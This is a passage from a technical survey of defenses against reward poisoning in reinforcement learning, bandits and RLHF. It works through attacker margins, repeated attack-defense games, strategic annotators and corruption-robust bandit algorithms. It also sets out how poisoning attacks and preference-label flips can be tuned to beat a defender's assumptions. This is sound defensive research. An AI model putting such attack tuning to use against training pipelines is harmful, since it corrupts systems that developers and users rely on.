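where $L$ is the target policy's loss, $\epsilon$ is the margin and $|S|$ is the number of states. In the three-action example, $L$ is 7 and the bound is 4, while the actual loss is 2.67. When the attack does a lot of damage and the margin is small, the defense therefore removes at least about half of the damage.

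No defense can guarantee cutting the loss by much more than half in every such environment. Suppose many actions are tied behind the target, but only one of them was really good before the attack. The defender can't tell which one from the poisoned rewards, so even a defender who avoids the target will almost always pick an action that is no better than it looks. If the good action was originally worth $x$ more than it now appears, the attacker must have raised the target by about $x$ as well. An agent that follows the poisoned rewards therefore loses about $2x$, while one that guesses among the many other actions loses nearly $x$.

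The target policy can outperform the defense policy when actions affect which states the agent visits. As a weight $\alpha_{s,a}$ grows, each policy's true score changes at a rate given by that policy's product with the same tied direction. If the target's rate is higher for any tied pair, then for some possible true rewards the target policy beats the defense by an arbitrarily large margin. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this can't happen if changing a single action barely alters where the agent spends its time. The condition is strict: if some policy spends only 1% of its time in some state, changing one action must not shift any state's share of time by more than 0.01 percentage points. The chain is far from meeting this condition, but the defense policy still does much better than the target there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

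### Guessing the margin

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's margin can usually infer it from the rewards. If a least-squares attack changed any rewards, the smallest gap between the target policy and its neighbors equals that margin. But unpoisoned rewards with a single best policy also have a smallest gap, so the defender has to decide whether an attack could have produced a gap of that size.

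Banihashem and colleagues let the defender choose $\epsilon_D$, the largest margin it considers possible. If the smallest gap is larger than $\epsilon_D$, the defender concludes that there was no attack and follows the apparent best policy. Otherwise, it treats the gap as the attacker's margin and runs the linear program. If there was an attack, every $\epsilon_D$ at or above the true margin leads to the same policy, so the defender loses nothing by not knowing the margin exactly.

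The table applies this rule to the three-action example. The smallest gap is 1 in every row.

| True rewards | Rewards the defender sees | Earnings with a ceiling below 1 | Earnings with a ceiling of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 9 | 7, 8, 7 | 3 | 7.33 |
| 7, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 7 | 8 | 7.33 |
| 10, 3, 9 | 10, 3, 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the ceiling is too low, which removes all the protection and leads the defender to believe wrongly that it is sure to earn 8. In the other two rows nobody has attacked, and a high ceiling makes the defender split its choices between the best action and genuine runners-up. In the last row, action 3's reward happens to be 1 below action 1's, so the defender mixes the two and loses 0.5.

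With a single state, a false alarm always reduces the agent's reward by less than the ceiling, because the defender mixes in only actions that trail the best one by at most that amount. A missed attack can reduce it by any amount, which favors a high ceiling, at least where a small loss is tolerable. With many states, a false alarm can do more harm, since the defender may mix in runners-up in each of them. On the chain, if the poisoned rewards had been genuine, a ceiling above 0.1 would have reduced the agent's score from 0.11 to 0.03.

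The method uses only the size of the smallest gap as evidence of an attack, but the number of ties is informative too. Measured rewards rarely put two or more policies at exactly the same distance behind the best one, whereas an attack that changes the rewards as little as possible often does. Several exact ties are therefore stronger evidence of an attack than a single narrow gap. An attacker who knows the ceiling could also change the rewards more to widen the gap, so the defender has to consider that response when choosing the ceiling.

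### Knowing how the attacker counts the cost

All these inferences depend on an assumption about what cost the attacker was minimizing. Banihashem and colleagues worked out what the defender can still guarantee under other assumptions.

| What the defender knows about the attacker's cost | Guaranteed minimum score | Finding the best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Not applicable |
| It is the largest single change | None in some environments | NP-hard |
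| It is a $p$-norm with a finite but unknown $p$ | Yes | NP-hard |
| It is the least-squares cost ($p=2$) | Yes | Linear program |
| It is the total change ($p=1$) | Yes | Convex program |

If the cost could be anything, every change to the rewards might have the same cost. The attacker would then have no reason to stay close to the true rewards, and a defender could learn nothing about them from the poisoned rewards.

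The failure under the largest-change measure is less obvious. Suppose the defender sees rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the margin is 1. The true rewards could have been

$$(1-x,\ \ x,\ -x,\ -x)$$

for any large $x$. To make action 1 win, the attacker has to raise it by $x$ and lower action 2 by $x$. Once it has paid for a largest change of $x$, it can also raise actions 3 and 4 by $x$ for free, which makes all three rivals look alike. Any one of the three could have been the good action. Whatever the agent does, it picks at least one of them no more than a third of the time. If that was the good one, the agent's average true reward falls without limit as $x$ grows.

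With only two rivals, the defender avoids this problem. In the three-action example, the attack that minimizes the largest change can produce rewards of 6, 7 and 6. A defender who splits evenly between actions 1 and 3 is sure to earn at least 6, because the attack must have lowered the reward of at least one of them by as much as it could have raised the other's. In this example, the split actually earns 9.5.

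If the defender knows only that the attacker's cost is some $p$-norm with finite $p$, it can still choose a policy that avoids every action of the target policy. Under any such cost, the attacker never raises the reward of a non-target action, so a policy made up entirely of those actions earns at least as much as it appears to. The defender can easily find the best of these policies, but improving on it is hard. Banihashem and colleagues show that even deciding whether the best guaranteed score is as high as the target's apparent score is NP-hard.

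When the attacker minimizes the total change to the rewards, the defender first works out which rewards such an attack might have raised. Their original values could have been arbitrarily low, so the defender never takes the corresponding actions and maximizes the poisoned score using the others. In the three-action example, the attacker can raise the reward for action 2 from 3 to 11, so the defender sees 10, 11 and 9. The defender rules out action 2 and picks action 1, which is also the best choice under the true rewards.

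The guarantee can fail if the defender assumes the wrong cost measure. Suppose it sees the same rewards of 10, 11 and 9 but believes that the attacker minimized the least-squares cost. It then finds one tie and mixes actions 1 and 2 equally, expecting to earn at least 10.5. It earns 6.5, which is still more than the 3 it would earn by following the poisoned rewards. A defender who is unsure which measure applies may be better off with the fallback policy, whose guarantee holds under both.

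### Experiments with ties and noise

Banihashem and colleagues also tested the least-squares defense in two larger environments. The navigation task has nine states and two actions. The agent loses 2.5 points each time it visits any of four states, gains 1 point in two others, and gets nothing in the remaining three. The grid world, adapted from the one that Ma and colleagues attacked, has 18 states and four actions. The penalties for bad and ordinary cells are unchanged, and the agent gains 2 points for trying to enter the goal. In both tasks, each move has a 10% chance of sending the agent to a random state, so every policy visits every state.

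| Task | Target policy's true score | Best policy's true score |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| Grid world | −1.75 | −0.70 |

The researchers tested attack margins and defender ceilings between 0.1 and 0.9. When the ceiling was at least as high as the margin, the defense scored clearly better than the target policy. When the ceiling was lower, the defender followed the target policy, as the theory predicts. The researchers published the scores as color maps rather than exact figures, so it is hard to say what fraction of the damage the defense repaired.

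They then added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. The attacker's margin was 0.1, the defender set no ceiling, and each result was an average over 100 runs. Noise added before the attack gave the attacker slightly wrong rewards, but its calculation still produced exact ties. Noise added after the attack broke the ties, and the defense did noticeably worse. In both cases, the defense still scored better than the target policy on average.

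In the three-action example, noise can break the tie between actions 1 and 3 and mislead the defender. Suppose it turns the poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7 into 7.02, 8 and 6.97. Action 1 is now 0.98 below action 2, and action 3 is 1.03 below. A defender who looks for exact ties for the smallest gap finds only action 1, so they mix it equally with action 2 and wrongly exclude action 3, whose true reward is 9. The agent then earns 6.5 on average instead of 7.33.

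The obvious remedy is to count near-ties as ties. Banihashem and colleagues normally allowed a difference of 0.0001, just enough to absorb rounding errors. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 made the defense more robust to noise, but could lower its score when there was none, because it also counted actions the attacker hadn't changed as tied. For example, if the true rewards are 10, 3 and 5.95, the attacker changes the first two to 6 and 7 but not the third. With the larger tolerance, the defender treats action 3 as tied with action 1 and earns 6.32 instead of 6.5. The researchers left a systematic way of choosing the tolerance to future work. A natural starting point would be the size of the measurement error, if the defender knows it.

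### How realistic are the assumptions?

The defender needs an accurate model of the environment's transitions to compute every neighboring policy's occupancy measure, and from those the gaps and the constraints. If it estimates the model from data, errors will make the ties inexact, much as noisy rewards do. They will also skew the directions in which the defender searches for the true rewards, and a larger tolerance doesn't correct that. An attacker who can also alter the transitions, like the one Rakhsha and colleagues studied, would leave the defender calculating from a false model.

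The method also needs a list of all states and actions, and a robot with continuous joint angles or a model that reads text has far too many states to list. For problems small enough to list, it is fast. On a personal computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, solving the defense problem took 0.05 seconds for a chain of four states and 1.83 seconds for 100 states. Computing the attack on the 100-state chain took 0.13 seconds. The worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the number of state-action pairs, so doubling the number of states could multiply it by 16. In the tests, going from 50 to 100 states only about tripled it.

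The weakest assumption is probably that the attacker knows the true environment exactly and finds the exact minimum-cost attack. An attacker that narrowly misses the minimum can spoil the inference unintentionally. If it lowers action 3's reward to 6 instead of 7, the defender sees rewards of 7, 8 and 6, finds one tie and mixes actions 1 and 2. The defender expects at least 7.5 but earns 6.5. The attacker's mistake raises the attack cost only from about 6.2 to 6.6.

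Changing rewards more than necessary doesn't always help the attacker. In the simple attack that leaves the target's reward at 3 and lowers the other two to 2, those two actions remain tied. The defender still mixes all three actions equally and earns 7.33, far more than its guaranteed 2.33. The outcome depends on whether the attacker leaves all the important rivals tied with each other, and whether it raises the target's reward by more than the defender's formula allows for.

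A defender also has to know how the attacker defines the margin. Ma and colleagues' attacker makes the target action's Q-value exceed every other action's by a fixed amount in every state. The same gap in Q-values produces a larger gap in scores in states the agent visits more often, so the resulting ties would appear in the Q-values but generally not in the scores. The program above is set up to find ties in the scores. The same approach should work for this attacker if the defender adjusts the constraints.

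### Attempts to go further

Banihashem and colleagues expected the worst-case approach to remain useful in large environments, where a neural network or another approximation replaces the table of states. Nobody appears to have published that extension, or one for rewards the defender must estimate from samples. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' 2026 survey cites only three papers on defenses against reward poisoning, and the two besides Banihashem and colleagues' address different problems. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies repeated rounds against an attacker who adapts to the defense. *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) trains deep reinforcement learning agents in several environments at once to make them harder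 to manipulate.

There seems to be no version for preference labels either. Yang, Xu and Lai's robust form of DPO relies on a limit on the number of flips, not on the attacker making as few as possible. An attacker who did so would leave a trace in preference data too. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons of the same two responses, 21 flips turn a 70–30 majority into 49–51, just enough to reverse it. But honest annotators also split almost evenly over many pairs of responses, so one narrow majority is weak evidence of an attack. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no majority to inspect. A defender would have to look for the trace in the trained reward model or policy, where a flip on one prompt also affects other prompts.

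## What if the attacker anticipates the defense?

The defense that relies on the attacker limiting its changes to the rewards fails if the attacker's margin exceeds the largest margin the defender considers possible. An attacker who knows this ceiling can therefore aim just above it, but a larger margin requires a larger change to the rewards.

### The price of a larger margin

In the example with three actions worth 10, 3 and 9, suppose the attacker wants action 2 to win by a margin of $\epsilon$ at the lowest least-squares cost. It raises action 2's reward to $(22+2\epsilon)/3$ and lowers the other two to $\epsilon$ below that. The cost is

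$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2 + \tfrac{26}{3}\epsilon + \tfrac{86}{3}} .$$

| Margin | Poisoned rewards | Least-squares cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 7 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 6.67, 8.67, 6.67 | 6.98 |
| 4 | 6, 10, 6 | 8.60 |

If the defender's ceiling covers the margin, the defender mixes the three actions equally and earns 7.33 in every row. If the ceiling is too low, the defender earns 3. Raising the ceiling from just under 1 to just under 4 increases the cost of a successful attack by about 40%.

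A ceiling protects the defender only from attackers who can't or won't use enough budget to exceed it. An attacker with a budget of 8 can reach a margin of about 3.26, so a ceiling of 3.5 stops it from forcing action 2. An attacker with a large enough budget can still exceed 3.5.

A high ceiling also causes more false alarms, which makes it hard for either side to settle on one number. It may lead the attacker to give up, but the defender would then earn more with a lower ceiling, which would make attacking worthwhile again. Banihashem and colleagues recognized this problem and left the analysis of the game to future work.

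### A game played over many rounds

Nika and colleagues took up the problem in 2023 by letting both sides learn from experience. Their game lasts $T$ rounds. The environment's transitions stay the same, but the true rewards can change from round to round. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker picks an attack parameter while the defender picks a defense parameter. In the least-squares version, these are the margin the attacker uses and the margin the defender assumes.
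2. The attacker sees the true rewards and poisons them.
3. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards and computes a policy from them.
4. The defender learns that policy's true score. The attacker learns the policy, the defender's parameter and the probabilities with which the defender chose it.

The attacker has no budget limit and uses a no-regret algorithm to improve its choices. The defender knows the attacker's method but not the parameter.

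The defender's regret compares its total score with that of the best single parameter in hindsight:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t(\theta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t(\theta_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameter the defender used in round $t$, and $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the true score of the policy the defender would have computed from that round's poisoned rewards with parameter $\theta$.

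This comparison keeps the attacker's choices fixed. Suppose the attacker used a margin of 1 in every round of the three-action example. In hindsight, the defender would have earned 7.33 per round with a ceiling of 1. But if the attacker had faced that ceiling in every round, it would have learned to use a slightly larger margin, and the defender would have earned 3. Low regret therefore means that the defender responded well to the attacks it received, but it might have earned more by influencing which attacks the attacker chose.

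### How quickly the defender can learn

The first method uses Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options when only the chosen option's result is visible. The defender gives each parameter a weight and picks parameters with larger weights more often, but keeps a small chance of trying each one. After each round, it divides the chosen parameter's score by the probability of picking it and uses this credit to increase the parameter's weight. For example, a parameter that scores 0.4 and has a 10% chance of being picked gets a credit of 4 when picked and 0 otherwise. Its average credit is 0.4, the same as its score, so being picked rarely doesn't lower its average credit.

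With $D$ parameters and scores between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$, whatever the attacker does. For 20 parameters, ignoring the constant, this bound is about 770 over 10,000 rounds and 7,700 over a million. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls from 0.077 to 0.0077.

Nika and colleagues prove that more information can't improve the square-root growth when the rewards follow no predictable pattern. Suppose one parameter leads to a policy that always scores 0.5, and another leads to a policy that scores 1 or 0 on a coin toss each round. No defender can expect to score more than $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. But the hindsight comparison uses whichever parameter turned out better, so its average score is higher by about 20 over 10,000 rounds and 200 over a million. Seeing the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round doesn't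 help, because past tosses don't predict the next one. With this extra information, however, the bound grows as $\sqrt{T\ln D}$, so the number of parameters, $D$, matters less.

A defender can learn faster if each round's rewards are an independent draw from the same distribution. The second method, OMDUCB-DARP, assumes both this and that the defender sees the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round. Because the defender knows how the attack works, it can calculate how every combination of attack and defense parameters would have performed. With 20 parameters on each side, the defender updates 400 averages per round instead of learning one score. It then prepares for the attacker to behave much as the attacker did in the previous round.

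The bound for this method depends on how much the attacker's strategy changes between rounds. The table omits constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

| Attacker's behavior | Growth of the regret bound | At 10,000 rounds | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same parameter | $\log T$ | 9 | 14 |
| Learns with Hedge | $T^{1/4}$ | 10 | 32 |
| Learns with certain other gradual methods | $T^{1/3}$ | 22 | 100 |
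| Anything (defender uses Exp3) | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 | 1,000 |

Hedge gradually shifts probability towards the choices that have done well so far. The proofs of the middle two rates also assume a particular learning speed for the attacker, which is slower in longer games. A real attacker could jump between margins instead, and a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's strategy has only the square-root guarantee.

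### Defenses that use less information

Nika and colleagues also show that simpler defenses can have linear regret, meaning their average loss per round never shrinks. An agent with no defense follows the attacker's target policy in every poisoned round, so it suffers the same kind of loss each time.

A defender who ignores the current, possibly poisoned rewards and learns only from the true rewards of earlier rounds can miss half the available reward when nobody attacks. In one example, a coin toss in each round decides which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Past rewards give no clue about the current round, so this defender gets $T/2$ on average over $T$ rounds. Without an attack, the current rewards are visible and correct, so a defender who uses them gets $T$. This result depends on the rewards changing, because a defender could learn fixed rewards from earlier rounds.

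Another defender uses the poisoned rewards and the history, but doesn't know which method the attacker is using. In the counterexample, the true rewards for three actions are either (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), with equal probability. The attacker uses a different method in each case, and both make the rewards look like (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). A defender told which method was used can recover the true rewards and earn 0.7 per round. The published proof has the uninformed defender guess between actions 1 and 3, which earns 0.55 on average. Always picking action 1 would earn 0.6, still 0.1 less per round than the informed defender. This comparison is demanding because the informed defender is told the attacker's method each time.

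### What the experiments tested

The experiments used the least-squares attack and gave each side the same 20 possible margins, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

The three tasks came from Banihashem and colleagues. The bandit task, which is the seven-action version of the 10, 3, 9 example, has 7 deterministic policies. The navigation task has 512, and the grid world has about 69 billion.

Over 10,000 rounds with unpredictable rewards, the Exp3 defense had sublinear regret in all three tasks. An agent with no defense and one that always assumed a margin of 0.5 both had linear regret. In the navigation task, the researchers also ran Exp3 directly on the 512 policies, ignoring the poisoned rewards. This version began to improve only late in the run because it had many more options to try. They didn't attempt this in the grid world, which has billions of policies. With random rewards, OMDUCB-DARP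 settled within 100 rounds, and in about 30 in the grid world. The final regrets are shown only as curves, without exact figures.

The fixed margin of 0.5 is a weak baseline because the attacker could choose a larger one. A defender that always assumed 0.95 would have covered every margin the attacker could use. This rule might have done well in the bandit task, where Nika and colleagues report that assuming a margin at least as large as the attacker's gave a nearly optimal policy. They say that overestimating the margin was not optimal in the navigation task, but they did not include the 0.95 rule among their baselines.

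For this attack, the defender could also read the margin from the smallest gap in the poisoned rewards, without learning, but in the repeated game it must choose its parameter before seeing those rewards. Learning is more useful against attacks whose parameter cannot be read from the rewards this way.

The experiments don't show whether a higher attack cost deters an attacker. The attacker's loss in each round was the distance between the agent's policy and the target, plus 0.01 times the least-squares cost, all multiplied by a constant. In the three-action example, a policy that never picks the target action is at a distance of 2, while the cost of an attack with a margin of 4 adds only 0.086. The attacker would prefer to leave the rewards alone only if the weight on cost were more than 0.23. With a margin of 1, the threshold is about 0.32. Raising the ceiling from just under 1 to just under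 4 would therefore deter only attackers whose weights lie between about 0.23 and 0.32.

This defense could work only if the defender knows the form of the attack and receives a true score after every round. An online shop that trains on customer ratings might use later returns and repeat purchases as scores, since they are harder to fake. But if the attacker can falsify the scores as well, the regret guarantee no longer applies to true performance. Corruption-robust learners avoid both requirements because they need only an upper bound on the total corruption.

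### Committing to a defense first

A defender might have to choose a policy that the attacker can study before acting. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) analyze this situation in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, for attackers who can change the environment's state or the agent's observations, actions or rewards. The attacker can make only changes from a permitted set, which represents what is physically possible or unlikely to raise suspicion.

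Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. McMahan and colleagues split each time step into four parts, one for each kind of change the attacker can make. The attacker's actions are the permitted changes, and its state records what has happened so far in the current step. The attacker's reward can be the agent's loss, or 1 whenever the agent's chosen action matches a target policy. If the environment has finitely many possible rewards, the attacker's problem is only polynomially larger than the original. An attacker who knows the environment and the agent's policy can solve it by planning, and one who doesn't can use a standard learning algorithm.

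The defender's problem is a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then responds. The defender looks for the policy that does best after the attacker's best response. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that hurts the defender most. Planning this way keeps the defender from preparing for one known attack and then facing a different one. Nika and colleagues did not analyze their own game with this order of play, leaving it to future work.

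Finding the best defense is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations, even when an approximate answer would do. The agent can no longer tell which state it is in, and the best policy may depend on everything it has seen. If the agent always sees the true state and there are finitely many possible rewards, efficient methods exist in two cases:

- The attacker only wants to minimize the agent's reward.
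- The task has a fixed number of steps, whatever the attacker wants.

If the number of steps is fixed, the defender works backwards from the last one. There, it calculates the attacker's best response to each action and picks the action with the best result for itself. It then uses the values of these results to solve the step before. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the attacker sees the agent's action before responding.

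McMahan and colleagues illustrate the method on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 time steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it enters or stays at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored areas near opposite corners. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. Under attack, its score falls to 0 if the attacker moves the agent, −100 if it falsifies what the agent sees, and −160 if it changes the agent's actions. The defense policy still earns 3 by taking a route between the unmonitored areas. The example favors the defender because a safe route of the same length exists.

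The main results concern an agent that has finished training, so they do not directly cover reward poisoning during learning. A learner is, in principle, a policy that depends on all its past experience, and the method for calculating attacks extends to policies with a finite memory. But the calculation grows with the number of possible histories, and with one state, two actions and two possible rewards, there are about a trillion after 20 steps.

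### Annotators who misreport for their own benefit

A dishonest annotator may want a model that suits their own taste or politics. Giving false labels takes no extra effort, since they are already labeling the data. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators have a reason to act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers $k$ annotators whose rewards are different linear functions of the same features. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across annotators. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can benefit from labeling according to a false reward function.

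One of their examples has two annotators and two possible responses. Response A has features (1/2, 1/2) and response B has features (3/4, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature and the second annotator only about the second, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A has an average reward of 0.5 and B has 0.375, so the developer's method picks A.

Suppose the first annotator labels as though their weights were (0.6, −0.8), pretending to dislike the second feature. With enough labels, the estimated averages become 0.2 for A and 0.225 for B, so the method picks B. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce the average reward from near its maximum to almost nothing.

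Complete protection can also greatly reduce reward. In the worst case, any strategyproof method provably achieves no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The proof uses a result from voting theory: a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce a terrible result for most voters.

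The proposed compromise estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose three annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third exaggerates and reports 5, the average rises from 0.53 to 1.9 but the median stays at 0.5. To move the median, the third annotator would have to report a weight below 0.5, which would lower the median when they want to raise it.

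With $d$ features and $n$ labels from each annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how well the data cover the possible policies. Quadrupling the labels from each annotator therefore halves the possible gain. With $k$ annotators, one part of the bound on the policy's shortfall grows as $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Doubling the number of annotators doubles that part, and each annotator would have to supply four times as many labels to cancel the increase. The guarantee also requires that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently. The example with responses A and B doesn't meet this condition, because choosing a response fixes both features at once.

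Exaggeration matters because RLHF infers how strong a preference is from how often an annotator chooses each response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a limiting case in which annotators can change which response wins but not how often it wins. In the paper's setting, RLHF then approaches a strategyproof voting rule. When annotators are honest, the gap between RLHF and this rule shrinks exponentially as their choices become more decisive.

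A developer could also use payments to encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a scheme based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the harm their reports cause to others. In the two-annotator example, the false report leaves the second annotator 0.5 worse off. If the first annotator must pay that amount, lying leaves them with 0.25, compared with 0.5 for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions peer prediction, which sets payments by comparing people's answers when there is no known correct answer.

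Existing payment schemes mostly cover labels collected once or before training, according to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). Workers who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunities to misreport now to gain influence later. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real systems. Payments also offer less protection against an attacker with outside funding, who may be willing to pay the 0.5 to change the model.

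## What can a defender guarantee knowing only a ceiling on the corruption?

A defender can use a corruption-robust learner knowing only an upper limit on the total corruption, without knowing the attacker's target, motives or how sparingly the attacker corrupts feedback. The learner's loss is guaranteed to grow only gradually with the amount of corrupted feedback.

### Bandits with some false rewards

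*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model in which most rewards are genuine and an attacker alters the rest. One example is click fraud, in which bots trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular. Feedback can also be misleading without an attacker, as when building work next door makes a good restaurant temporarily unpleasant.

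In each round, the attacker sees the reward that every arm would give and the probability with which the learner will pick each arm, but not the pick itself. It can then change any of the rewards, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. The total corruption adds up the largest change in each round:

$$C = \sum_t \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)|,$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the true reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the altered one.

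Ordinary bandit algorithms can fail even when $C$ is small. Active arm elimination, a relative of UCB, pulls the arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. When one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner drops the lower arm for good. Ignoring constants, dropping an arm that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ takes about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls of that arm, where $T$ is the number of rounds. That is 345 pulls if $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $T$ is a million. An attacker who corrupts those early rewards can make the learner drop the best arm and lose about 200,000 in reward over the rest of the run.

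### Wider confidence intervals

After $n$ pulls of an arm, the attacker can have shifted the arm's observed average by at most $C/n$. If the defender knows $C$, the learner can therefore extend the confidence interval by $C/n$ on each side. The interval still contains the true average with high probability, so the learner keeps the best arm.

The learner also takes longer to drop the bad arms. Suppose $C$ is 50. The extra allowance is then 0.5 after 100 pulls, when the averages are almost useless, and 0.05 after 1,000. The attack can shrink the best arm's apparent lead by two allowances, and the learner drops the weaker arm only when the remaining lead exceeds another two. Leaving noise aside, the learner is therefore sure to drop an arm that is worse by 0.2 after about 1,000 pulls, and one that is worse by 0.1 after about 2,000. In both cases it loses 200 in reward, which is $4C$.

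The learner incurs this loss even if nobody attacks, because the intervals depend on the ceiling, not the actual corruption. Raising the ceiling from 50 to 5,000 raises the loss from 200 to 20,000 for each bad arm, if training lasts long enough. If the actual corruption exceeds the ceiling, the guarantee no longer holds.

### When the ceiling is unknown

Lykouris and colleagues also designed a learner that does not need to know $C$. It runs several copies of the elimination algorithm and picks one at random to act in each round. A copy that acts in one round out of 64 receives, on average, 1/64 of the corruption. If $C$ is 50, that is less than 1, so this copy behaves almost as it would without an attack. Copies that act more often learn faster, but corruption can mislead them more easily. Whenever a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too, which eventually corrects their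 mistakes.

With $K$ arms, the learner's regret is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{K\,C\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm. A learner that knows $C$ can do without the factor $K\log(KT/\delta)$ in the corruption term. For ten arms, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, that factor is about 207. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the layered design to problems with infinitely many options, such as choosing a price, where nearby options give similar rewards.

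Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed most of this penalty with a simpler algorithm called BARBAR. It never drops an arm for good:

1. The learner divides training into epochs, which get roughly four times longer each time.
2. At the start of an epoch, it estimates how far each arm trails the best one, using only rewards from the previous epoch.
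3. It gives each arm a number of pulls proportional to 1 divided by the square of that gap. An arm that seems 0.5 worse gets 4 units of pulls, and an arm that seems 0.125 worse gets 64.
4. It pulls the arms at random in these proportions.

Suppose the attacker corrupts one arm's rewards by a total of $C_m$ over an epoch of $N$ rounds. If the learner pulls that arm in a share $q$ of the rounds, about $qC_m$ of the corruption reaches the learner, spread over $qN$ pulls. The arm's average reward therefore shifts by about $C_m/N$, however rarely the learner pulls it. This error affects the next epoch, which is at most $4K$ times as long, so the extra loss there is at most proportional to $KC_m$. In the proof, the influence of old corruption then shrinks eightfold with each epoch, while the epochs grow about fourfold. The later losses therefore halve each time, and their sum is also at most proportional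 to $KC_m$.

The resulting bound has the form that most later work aims for, ordinary regret plus a separate term for the corruption:

$$O\left(KC + \sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\Big(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\Big)\right).$$

Suppose nine of ten arms are each 0.1 worse than the best, and $C$ is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the layered learner's bound is about 90,000 and BARBAR's is 1,090. But the constants are large. Over a million rounds with $\delta = 0.01$, BARBAR's published settings make it pull each of the ten arms about 12,300 times in the first epoch, before it uses any of the results. A practical version would need smaller constants, which the proof does not cover.

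Gupta and colleagues gave an example in which BARBAR loses an amount proportional to $KC$, and left open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor $K$. BARBAR's weakness is that the length of an epoch depends on the observed rewards, so the attacker can lengthen it. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) presents a successor, BARBAT, whose epoch lengths do not depend on the rewards. BARBAT gives the spare rounds in each epoch to the arm that did best in the previous one.

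### The unavoidable loss

No learner can avoid a loss proportional to $C$. Suppose there are two arms whose averages differ by $\Delta$, and either could be the better one. The attacker can use all of $C$ to lower the better arm's average by $\Delta$ for $C/\Delta$ rounds, which makes the arms look identical during those rounds. In at least one of the two cases, the learner picks the worse arm at least half the time and so loses at least $C/2$ in true reward.

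Lykouris and colleagues, who score the learner on the altered rewards, prove a related limit for any algorithm whose regret on clean data grows only with $\log T$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, such an algorithm has regret of order $T^\epsilon$ with constant probability on some problem with corruption of order $T^\epsilon$.

These guarantees don't contradict Liu and Shroff's attack on every good bandit algorithm, because that attacker sees each pick before acting. The guarantees assume an attacker who must choose its changes before seeing the pick, and $C$ counts those changes even for arms the learner didn't pull. Lowering one arm by 0.5 for a million rounds gives a $C$ of 500,000, which makes the guarantee useless. BARBAR and the layered learner therefore offer no protection from an attacker who reacts to each pick, even if very few of the recorded rewards are false.

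The wider confidence intervals avoid this weakness because an arm's recorded average moves by at most $C/n$ whether or not the attacker saw the pick. Here $C$ needs to cover only changes to rewards the learner received. Knowing the ceiling thus gives the defender both a smaller bound and protection against a better-informed attacker.

### Several states and stored data

*Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to environments with several states, where the attacker may corrupt both rewards and transitions. The paper proves that eliminating actions that look bad, as in a bandit, does not work well on its own there. Its learner combines elimination with bonuses for unexplored actions, and adapts to an unknown amount of corruption.

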